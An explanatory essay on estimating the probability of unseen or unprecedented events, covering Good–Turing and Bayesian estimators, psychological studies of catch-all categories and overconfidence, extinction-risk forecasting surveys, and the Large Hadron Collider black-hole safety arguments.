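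Small samples make the problem worse. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) work through an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. Its answers fall into six types, three of them seen once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is 20%. The true figure is 21%, but the estimate is this close partly by luck. One more or one fewer type seen once would have moved it by almost 7 points, and the three types seen once were not rare, since each had a true probability of 13% to 15%. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose pulling the estimate towards 50% when it depends heavily on types seen once. In their 360 experiments, this gave steadier results for small samples with many rare types, though on artificial data its estimates of the unseen probability were about as good overall as those of plain Good–Turing.

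A Bayesian can instead start with a prior over the ways probability might be divided among an unlimited number of types. The best-known such prior is the Dirichlet process. It has one parameter, θ, and after n observations the probability of a new type is θ/(θ + n). As Navarro and Kemp (2017) explain in *None of the above*, θ works like a count of imaginary earlier observations of "something new". With θ = 5 and 200 accidents, the probability that the next accident has a new cause is 5/205, or about 2.4%.

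### Why the two answers differ

The Good–Turing figure depends on the number of causes seen only once, here 14, whereas the Dirichlet calculation depends only on the total number of observations once someone has chosen θ. Navarro and Kemp illustrate this with two boxes of chocolates. The first has yielded three chocolates of one kind and one of another. The second has yielded four chocolates, all of different kinds. A Dirichlet process gives the same probability of a new kind from either box, although the second seems much more likely to yield one.

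In the accident example, θ = 5 also fits the record poorly. It predicts about 19 causes in 200 accidents, five of them seen once, but the board found 30 causes, 14 of them seen once. Raising θ to 15 gives the same 7% as Good–Turing and the right number of causes seen once, but it raises the expected total to about 40 causes, which is too high.

A second parameter, α, between 0 and 1, removes this rigidity. The probability of a new type becomes (θ + αk)/(θ + n), where k is the number of types seen so far, so each new type raises the probability of another. With θ = 5, α = 0.3, n = 200 and k = 30 causes, the probability is 14/205, or 6.8%. Setting α to zero gives the Dirichlet process.

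The gap between 2.4% and 7% therefore doesn't reflect a deep conflict between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics. Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014) prove in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* that for large samples the two-parameter estimates agree with smoothed Good–Turing estimates, in which a smooth series replaces the irregular counts of types seen once, twice and so on. Cerquetti (2019) shows in *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model* that the exact form of Good's estimate agrees with the Bayesian one at any sample size if the population comes from the two-parameter prior. But analysts still have to set the parameters. Navarro and Kemp treat θ as a free parameter, and Arbel, Favaro and colleagues (2015) note in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for discovery probabilities* that the parameters need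 to be suitably estimated, for example from the data.

### Betting on novelty before it has a name

These formulas came from statistics and genetics. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022, revised 2025) asks whether they can also describe the beliefs of a person who has no idea what she will find. If she has never heard of metal fatigue, she cannot have a credence in "the third accident will be due to metal fatigue", but she can have one in "the third accident will have a new cause" or "the third accident will have the same cause as the first".

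Her beliefs are then about patterns of sameness. Three accidents can form five patterns: all three have the same cause, all three have different causes, or two share a cause and the first, second or third is the odd one out. If she thinks that every accident arises in the same way, she has no reason to favour one position for the odd one out, so those three patterns should be equally probable. Partition exchangeability is the general version of this condition, under which any two patterns with the same group sizes have the same probability. (The partition here is of the accidents, which she groups by cause.)

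Schipper then works out which betting preferences correspond to each formula. For the Dirichlet process, one bet is enough to find θ. After the first accident, a person states how much she would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the second accident has a different cause. If she is neutral about risk, her price is θ/(1 + θ), so a price of about 83 cents means θ = 5. De Morgan's rule, perhaps the oldest for predicting novelty, sets θ = 1, which gives a price of 50 cents. After 200 accidents, it gives a new cause a probability of 1/201.

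Schipper shows that partition exchangeable beliefs need not obey reverse Bayesianism, the rule that a discovery leaves the ratios between old credences unchanged. Suppose someone with such beliefs has seen cause A once and cause B twice. She uses the two-parameter formula with θ = 1, and she initially gave equal probability to α = 0 and α = 0.8. She now thinks B is 2.3 times as probable as A for the next accident. If the next accident has a new cause, C, the ratio rises to 2.6. The discovery makes the higher α more credible, and under a high α many causes occur only once, which lowers the probability of A proportionally more than that of B.

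This seems a reasonable way to learn, which counts against treating reverse Bayesianism as a requirement of rationality. The ratio cannot change if the parameters are fixed in advance. Schipper proves that De Morgan's rule, the Dirichlet rule and the two-parameter rule all satisfy reverse Bayesianism.

Schipper also points out that beliefs of this kind are only about whether something new occurs, not what it is like, so a discovery cannot overturn the person's view of how accidents happen. For the same reason, these formulas can give a prior for a catch-all hypothesis but not its likelihood.

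### Order and categories

All these rules assume that the order of the observations does not matter. Suppose all 30 causes had appeared by the 50th accident and the next 150 accidents brought nothing new. Applying Laplace's rule to those 150 gives a new cause a probability of 1/152, or 0.7%. Suppose instead that the 14 causes seen once all appeared in the last 50 accidents, after airlines introduced a new type of aircraft. Then at least 28% of recent accidents had a new cause. The Good–Turing estimate is 7% in both cases. Order can also matter because accident investigators try to get the causes they find removed, which would make those causes less likely to recur.

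The answer also depends on how causes are grouped. Suppose six of the 14 causes seen once were faults in different sensors, and a new chief investigator merges them into "sensor failure". She also moves four others, all different slips by mechanics, into an existing category, "maintenance error". Only four causes seen once remain, so the Good–Turing estimate falls from 7% to 2%, although the accidents are the same. The table shows this change and two more extreme ones. The last column uses θ = 5 and α = 0.3.

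| Categories | Causes | Seen once | Good–Turing | Dirichlet process, θ = 5 | Two parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four broad headings | 4 | 0 | 0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Sensors and maintenance merged | 21 | 4 | 2% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Original list | 30 | 14 | 7% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| Every accident its own cause | 200 | 200 | 100% | 2.4% | 31.7% |

The Dirichlet figure stays the same only because the calculation ignores the categories. A cause that is new under the broad headings is also new on the detailed list, but the reverse need not hold. So the probability of novelty should usually be higher on the detailed list, and anyone who uses a Dirichlet process for both needs a larger θ for the detailed list.

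The 2% and 7% figures are both correct, because they answer different questions. This helps if the board knows which question it is asking. If it wants to know whether its pilots' training will cover the next emergency, for instance, it should group together causes that call for the same response. But a person who wants to know how much probability to reserve for "something nobody has thought of" often has no such purpose to determine the categories. The statistician Peter Walley argued that in this situation the answer should not depend on how one sets out the possibilities, and Schipper suggests that a set of probabilities may suit this situation better than a single one.

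Laplace's rule has the same problem when time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a probability of 1/3 for an earthquake in the next decade, while one who uses ten yearly trials gets 10/21, or 48%. The two answers differ because a uniform prior over the yearly chance is a different assumption from a uniform prior over the chance per decade. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that doesn't depend on the choice of unit. If an event has not happened in T years, the probability that it will not happen in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T), which makes an earthquake in the next decade 50% probable.

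### Events without a run of similar cases

The time-invariant formula gives strange results for anything recent. Suppose a technology has existed for two years without causing a famine. The formula puts the probability that it will cause one in the next twenty years at 1 − 1/(1 + 20/2), or 91%. It gives the same 91% for any other event the technology has not yet caused, such as the end of all famines. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is unreliable when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short.

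The other methods do no better with an unprecedented event. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half. A Dirichlet process gives the first observation a probability of 1 of being new, whatever θ is, and the Good–Turing estimate is undefined because it divides by zero. No record could contain an earlier case of human extinction, because no one would have survived to keep it.

A longer record of other events is of limited help, because the Good–Turing figure covers all unseen causes together. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results about this total do not give the probability of any single unseen outcome. If an engineer warns that a solar storm could bring down an aircraft by a route nobody has considered, she cannot work out from the board's 7% how much of it belongs to her theory. Her theory's share might be nearly all of the 7% or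 one part in a million.

Very small total probabilities are also hard to estimate with low relative error. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the unseen probability has reliably low relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. So a count of past surprises can support reserving 2% or 7% for a surprise in the next accident of a long series, but not 10⁻⁹.

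Grant and Quiggin suggest that a decision-maker can act without estimating how much probability to reserve, by ruling out actions when induction gives reason to expect unforeseen consequences. They connect this idea with the precautionary principle in environmental regulation. But experience gives reason to expect unforeseen consequences from almost every new action, including many that turned out well, so applying the rule strictly would forbid most new medicines.

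## How well do people judge leftover categories and very small probabilities?

Without a usable count of past surprises, people have to estimate the probability of "something else" by judgement. Psychologists have tested such judgements since the 1970s. They usually find that people assign too little probability to possibilities not on the list they are given, and that people who claim to be nearly certain are wrong far more often than they expect.

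### Why a car fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge a leftover category. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches, and theirs showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 delays due to a car not starting were caused by each branch. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

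Two other groups saw the tree with three of the named branches missing, so the problems on those branches now belonged under "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the figures for one of these groups in *Facts vs. Fears*. Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of the delays to other problems and 39% to the starting system, the ignition and mischief together. Students who saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to other problems. They attributed only about twice the original 7.8%, and most of the 39% went to the branches they could still see.

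Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. An engineer who forgets a branch may therefore underestimate both the total risk and the share due to unlisted causes.

The 46.8% comes from other students' answers, not a count of real breakdowns, so it may not be the true share. But the groups gave different answers to the same question about the same cars, so they can't both be right.

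The students may have trusted the diagram. If an expert draws a tree with three branches, it is reasonable to infer that those three cause most of the trouble. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested this explanation by varying how credible the story behind the tree was. They also tested ambiguity, which lets people file an unlisted cause under a listed branch, and availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity adds to the problem.

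If availability is the main cause, a reminder that the list is incomplete will not help much, since the students had one. The doctor with the feverish child would do better to ask a colleague to suggest other illnesses before she decides how much probability to reserve for those not on her list.

### Spelling out the members of a class

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description calls up a certain amount of evidence, which they call its support, s. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is then:

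P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose strep throat has a support of 3 in the doctor's mind and "another infection" has a support of 2. She gives strep throat a probability of 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60. Then a colleague rewords the alternative as "glandular fever, measles or any other infection". The new wording covers the same illnesses, but the names remind her of more evidence, so the alternative's support rises to 4. Her probability for strep throat drops to 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43.

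Tversky and Koehler call this rewording "unpacking". In one of their experiments, people gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. When people judged the parts separately, the averages were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Fischhoff and colleagues found the same effect with fault trees, where a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches.

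The effect appears even when the extra detail is random, so people can't take it as a hint from the experimenter. Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities.

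Support theory also predicts that people's probabilities for a statement and its denial add up to 1. Idson, Krantz and colleagues challenge this prediction in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, with experiments in which the totals were sometimes above 1 and sometimes below. So the doctor's judgment can depend on whether she is asked for the probability of "something else" or the probability that the illness is on her list, even though either answer should determine the other.

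Unpacking improved the answers about natural deaths. According to Slovic and colleagues, diseases killed about 15 times as many Americans as accidents did, so even 73% was too low. But unpacking can inflate a risk that people already exaggerate. Slovic and colleagues report that people overestimated most rare causes of death, such as tornadoes and botulism, and underestimated most common ones. People's estimates of the deaths from each cause had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number that newspapers reported. The correlation rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for another after allowing for how common each cause really was.

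Talking about a remote hazard can make it seem more probable, regardless of the evidence. Slovic and colleagues give the example of scientists who drew public attention to hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA and soon regretted it, as increasingly frightening scenarios got more and more publicity. A list of ways a disaster could happen may make readers consider possibilities they had neglected, or it may make them overestimate the probability of a vivid scenario. They usually can't tell which it has done without an independent estimate of the disaster's total probability.

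### Recognising something new

People do better when they can see a sample. In two of Navarro and Kemp's four experiments on how people infer new categories, participants saw how earlier objects were distributed among categories and estimated the probability that the next one would belong to a new category. Their estimates fell when another object from a familiar category appeared and rose when one from a new category did.

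Participants also used a less obvious clue, which was how evenly the sample was split between kinds. Suppose six chocolates from a box include only two kinds. A third kind seems more likely if the split is five and one than if it is three and three, because an uneven split suggests that the box contains rare kinds, some of which the sample may have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which is the share of the sample made up of kinds seen exactly once, is 1/6 for the uneven split and zero for the even one.

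In the other two experiments, participants saw a new object and decided whether it belonged to a familiar category or a new one. Their choices depended on both how closely it resembled earlier objects and how those objects were distributed. Navarro and Kemp compared six Bayesian models with these results. The best-fitting models were hierarchical ones, in which the learner also infers from the sample how readily new categories appear.

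These results concern the direction in which people's estimates move, so they don't show that anyone can accurately estimate the probability of something new. Still, they suggest that people don't generally overlook unlisted possibilities. The students with the shortened fault tree had no sample of breakdowns to look at and had to recall the missing causes themselves.

### Near certainty

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often they turn out to be right. A well-calibrated person who gives odds of 100 to 1 on many answers will get about one in 101 of them wrong. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were correct. Their accuracy roughly matched their odds up to 3 to 1. As the odds rose further, accuracy barely improved until the odds exceeded 100 to 1.

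| Stated odds of being right | Errors if well calibrated | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 0.0001% or less | 10% |

People who gave the highest odds were more accurate than the others, but they made errors at least 100,000 times as often as their odds implied. A 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration helped only a little. Afterwards people still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on about a third of the questions, and 17% of those answers were wrong. In related studies, most participants were willing to bet money on their odds. They lost a good deal, which the researchers gave back.

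Some of these errors came from shared false impressions. For example, 30% of the participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicides were more common than suicides, when the reverse was true. A set with fewer misleading questions might have produced fewer confident errors, though people were just as overconfident on general-knowledge questions.

Experts make similar mistakes when they go beyond their data. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it failed, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. If their errors had been independent, seven well-calibrated experts would have had a 1 in 128 chance of all missing. But they were all predicting the same embankment, so one shared mistake could explain the result.

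Regular feedback seems to help. In a three-year tournament, thousands of people forecast political events, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, with most of the excess in the most confident forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls people who do exceptionally well in such tournaments "superforecasters". The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues objected that these tournaments reveal little about extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the tournaments were never meant to assess such events. They were meant to help intelligence analysts make better judgements, which required questions that would be settled quickly. A good record on those questions is evidence of skill with probabilities like 5% or 60%, but it doesn't show how well the same person can tell one in 10,000 from one in 10 million.

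### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found that people's estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on the form of the question. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median specialist put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the public, whose median answer was 5%.

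In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The answers for extinction caused by AI fell almost as far, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

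With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would choose very different amounts depending on which survey they used.

There is little reason to trust either median. People who answer in percentages tend to think in whole numbers, which makes it hard to express anything below 1% except zero. But the follow-up survey changed the examples as well as the format, and several of the new examples were extremely small probabilities. A participant with no definite opinion could easily have picked a number in the same range. If the risk stayed constant, 1 in 15 million by 2100 would mean humanity could expect to last about a billion years, which is a very strong claim to base on a quick survey answer.

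Commenters on the announcement proposed testing the two influences separately. One version would give the lightning and president examples as percentages, and another would keep "1 in X" but use more common events, such as a die landing on five. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's specialists, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who were used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a 750-fold difference. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) cites the 750,000-fold difference to argue that a later survey of experts should have paid more attention to wording.

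The tournament forecasters also disagreed widely among themselves. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the 5th percentile of nonzero answers for extinction caused by AI was about 1.2 in 100 million a year, or roughly one in a million by 2100. The median superforecaster's figure was 0.38%, about 4,000 times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

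### Scoring a forecast of something rare

Forecasters usually improve by finding out how wrong they were, but scores are little help with very small probabilities. Suppose Ana gives an event a probability of 1% and Ben gives it one in a million. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the event does not happen, Ana scores 0.0001 and Ben scores almost zero. If it does happen, Ana scores 0.98 and Ben scores 1.00, although Ben's probability was 10,000 times smaller.

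The logarithmic score separates them more clearly. It is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so if the event occurs, Ana scores 4.6 and Ben 13.8. If it doesn't occur, Ana's penalty is only 0.01. The record would favour Ben's probabilities over Ana's by 20 to 1 only after about 300 independent events of this kind had all failed to occur. Favouring one in a million over one in 100,000 by the same ratio would take about 330,000 such events.

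*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers short-term forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well. Simple statistical rules also scored well, partly because many questions asked about improbable events, which did not occur, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People's accuracy on these questions was not correlated with their beliefs about threats to humanity's existence, so the results give no reason to prefer the high or the low estimates of extinction risk.

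Combining forecasts helped more, with the median forecast about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But when a group starts from the same misleading number, as the graduates may have done in both surveys, the median will be misleading too.

### A million statements

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, proposed a way to test a very small probability without waiting for the event. His example was the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world. He reasoned that if he put that chance at one in a million, he should be able to make a million statements of equal authority and be wrong about once, which he did not think he could do.

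The pseudonymous writer komponisto replied two years later in *Advancing Certainty* (2010). One objection is that making a million statements, at one every ten seconds, would take months, and anybody would make mistakes from exhaustion. komponisto suggests imagining instead that you program your whole model of the world into a computer, feed it the evidence from thousands of cases and watch the verdicts scroll past. Most people would then expect fewer errors.

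The change of picture removes fatigue but not mistakes in the model. It may even make them worse, because one false assumption could spoil thousands of verdicts at once, whereas a tired speaker's slips would be scattered. komponisto's main argument is better. A probability is supposed to measure the strength of the evidence, and a feeling of modesty is not evidence. Anyone who thinks the model might be wrong must include that possibility in it, and needs a better reason than the general remark that science has been wrong before. Scientists can find out why a famous calculation failed and avoid the same mistake, which makes the old failure weaker evidence against new work.

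Learning from old mistakes reduces the error rate but can't bring it to zero, because unknown mistakes may remain. Feynman, for example, still allowed for a new fault in the Shuttle's engines after engineers had apparently cured many of the old ones.

Some readers replied to komponisto that standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who makes no errors, while people run on "error-prone hardware". One argued that a person who makes one error in 100,000 calculations should never state a probability below 1 in 100,000. Suppose she offers odds of 100 million to 1 on each of 100,000 claims, and people bet a dollar against every one. If a single claim is false, she collects about $100,000 and pays out $100 million.

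This argument assumes that a faulty calculation always leads to a false conclusion. But a student can make a mistake in proving a true theorem, and a physicist who miscalculates the chance that a marble statue will wave its hand doesn't make the statue more likely to wave. komponisto used the statue to show what a blanket correction would imply. If surveys of overconfident people meant that nobody could assign a probability below 1%, physicists would have to expect about one statue in a hundred to wave. A reasoner's error rate does matter, but how much it should change a particular probability depends on what is likely to be true if the reasoning is wrong.

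The test also requires a million statements, which are easy to find if they can all be alike. The Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so the probability that the next meteorite will land on a given square metre is roughly 2 in a quadrillion. Anyone could name a million square metres, say that the meteorite will miss each of them and expect to be right every time. But the same argument supports all million statements, so success would show only that this argument works and would provide no evidence about a claim in particle physics.

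One reader of *Advancing Certainty* pointed out that a million such statements probably don't exist if they have to come from different subjects and rest on separate reasoning, but that a person can still be in a strong position to calculate very small odds in particular cases. A specialist who made one carefully checked safety claim every week for 40 years would make about 2,080. Even if none of them failed, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next one a 1 in 2,082 chance of failing. Her record alone can't support a figure of one in a million, so an outsider who trusts her only because of it shouldn't use that figure.

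The test is therefore a good check on whether a tiny probability rests on somebody's general reliability, but it can't set a minimum for every claim. If the specialist never gave any claim a probability below 1 in 2,082, she would have to give that probability to each square metre the next meteorite might hit, and her probabilities would add up to about 245 billion instead of 1.

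## What does doubt about an argument or a classification do to a tiny probability?

A probability as small as one in a billion usually comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. The physicist Adrian Kent raised this problem in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), a paper on whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. He observed that physicists often drop a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, but that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg expressed the problem as a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2008).

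Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. X can happen with A true or with A false, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that X and A are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of X given A, written P(X|A). Rewriting both cases in this way gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

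Experts who calculate a risk provide only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe X if their argument A is sound. Suppose they put it at one in a billion. A reader thinks the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about one in a billion, to the total probability. The case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the experts' figure. If the experts refined their figure to one in a trillion, the total would barely change.

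The same doubt makes little difference to a larger probability. If the experts had said 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would leave the total between 9.99% and 10.09%, whatever the probability of X given a flaw.

That last probability, P(X|not A), is the hardest of the four to estimate because "not A" is a catch-all hypothesis that covers everything from a misplaced decimal point to an undiscovered law of nature. The astronomers lacked the same kind of likelihood for unknown causes of a dimming star.

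### How often arguments fail

There is some evidence about P(not A). Ord and colleagues start with the retraction rate, which was about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Cokol and others estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Even this may be too low, since journals normally retract a paper only when somebody notices a serious flaw. For simple arithmetic, Ord and colleagues look at hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases even though lives depend on it. They suggest that risk analysts might get one simple calculation in 1,000 wrong.

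More recently, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used the language model GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes. The system flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and a potentially substantive one, which might affect the results or how readers interpret them, in 24% to 36%, depending on the conference or journal. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes they checked. This check matters because language models can report far too many errors. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they read, but some of these were not errors and others were trivial.

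These rates can't go directly into the formula, because a paper can contain mistakes and still reach the right conclusion. If A means "free of mistakes", P(not A) is close to 1 for AI papers, but P(X|not A) is low because most mistakes are harmless. If A means "right about the probability of X", P(not A) is lower and P(X|not A) is higher. Either meaning is fine as long as it is the same for both probabilities. Combining P(not A) from the first meaning with P(X|not A) from the second would exaggerate the risk.

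Ord and colleagues also divide the ways an argument can fail. The background theory must be adequate (T), the model that applies it to the case must be adequate (M), and the calculation must be correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" here means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is false, but it is adequate for predicting the path of an asteroid. History offers failures of all three parts:

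- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which produces more heat.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

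The division helps show where more checking would be useful. If T has a probability of 0.999, M 0.99 and C 0.998, the argument has a 1.3% chance of being flawed. Perfect arithmetic would only reduce that to 1.1%, because most of the doubt is about the model.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, a laboratory near Geneva, was about to start. Some people feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's main answer was that cosmic rays had already caused such collisions without destroying the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy had struck the Earth since it formed. The collider's two largest detectors would each record about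 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth had already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 collider programmes. Including collisions with all the stars in the visible universe raises the total to about 10³¹ programmes.

After 100,000 uneventful programmes, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that the next one will cause a disaster, and after 10³¹ it gives about 10⁻³¹. But the rule applies only if the collider's collisions are like nature's, and their products can differ in speed. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything they create keeps moving very fast. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. A stable black hole with no electric charge could therefore pass harmlessly through the Earth if a cosmic ray made it, while one made in the collider could remain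 inside the Earth.

Using the Earth's survival as evidence is also a problem, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed this out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* and instead used the Earth's fairly late formation to argue that natural catastrophes of this size happen at most once in a billion years. Ord and colleagues treat this as correcting a flaw that went unnoticed for five years while an earlier collider was running. But Kent argues in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction is also wrong. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed. For most of the dangers that Tegmark and Bostrom discuss, we then can't infer anything about the rate from the Earth's formation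 date.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with the difference in speed by giving several arguments, each of which covers cases where the previous one fails:

1. Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists expect on theoretical grounds but have not observed directly.
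2. If they don't evaporate, they probably can't lose their electric charge either, because the two processes depend on similar principles. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, which are both still here.
3. If they are somehow both stable and neutral, they either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

The last argument uses white dwarfs, the very dense remnants of dead stars. A collider could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short distances. If gravity is stronger only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to grow than the solar system will last. If the extra strength extends beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside white dwarfs and consumed them long ago, yet astronomers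 see white dwarfs over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case.

Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, later found a weakness in these calculations. Giddings and Mangano had simplified their estimate of how many black holes the Earth would trap, and for a collider with about seven times the energy, the same simplification misses 30% to 50% of them. This did not weaken the safety argument for the existing collider, because Giddings and Mangano had already assumed in their main argument that the Earth would trap some. But Sokolov and Pshirkov also found that the white dwarf argument does not fully cover neutral black holes at the larger collider.

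### What probability is left?

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. According to Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Mangano said in a talk that the probability of a particular white dwarf surviving would be below 10⁻⁴⁰ if dangerous black holes were possible. This figure is a likelihood, and it assumes that the model of white dwarfs is correct. Johnson replies that 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10 might be a fairer estimate of the chance that the safety assessment contains an error.

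Johnson also describes how the case for safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that CERN's collider might. CERN relied on Hawking radiation in 2003, but a pioneer of the theory questioned it the next year, and CERN commissioned new work. This history is a good reason to raise P(not A), since confident arguments had already failed. It gives much less reason to raise P(X|not A), because each time an argument failed, there was still no evidence of danger.

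Ord and colleagues asked how small P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths and assumed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. The overall probability of disaster would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

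For black holes, such an argument is available. Suppose the white dwarf calculation is wrong. A disaster would still require gravity to be strong at the collider's energies, and the black holes to be stable, neutral and fast-growing. Giving each of these four conditions a probability of 1 in 10, given the ones before it, yields 1 in 10,000 for all four. That estimate seems high, and *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) notes that searches at the collider have found no microscopic black holes. Multiplying by a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw gives 10⁻⁸, or 65 expected deaths. This is well within the limit, but 10⁻⁸ is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰, and it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

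Adding independent arguments is the best way to lower the total probability, because all of them have to fail. In *It is hard not to write satire*, Sandberg (2008) discusses a fear that the collider's liquid helium coolant might explode, and counts about seven independent reasons why it could not. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven were wrong would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if there were even a one in a million chance that all seven shared a mistaken assumption, that would be 100 million times as likely as seven separate failures.

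### Internal and external probability

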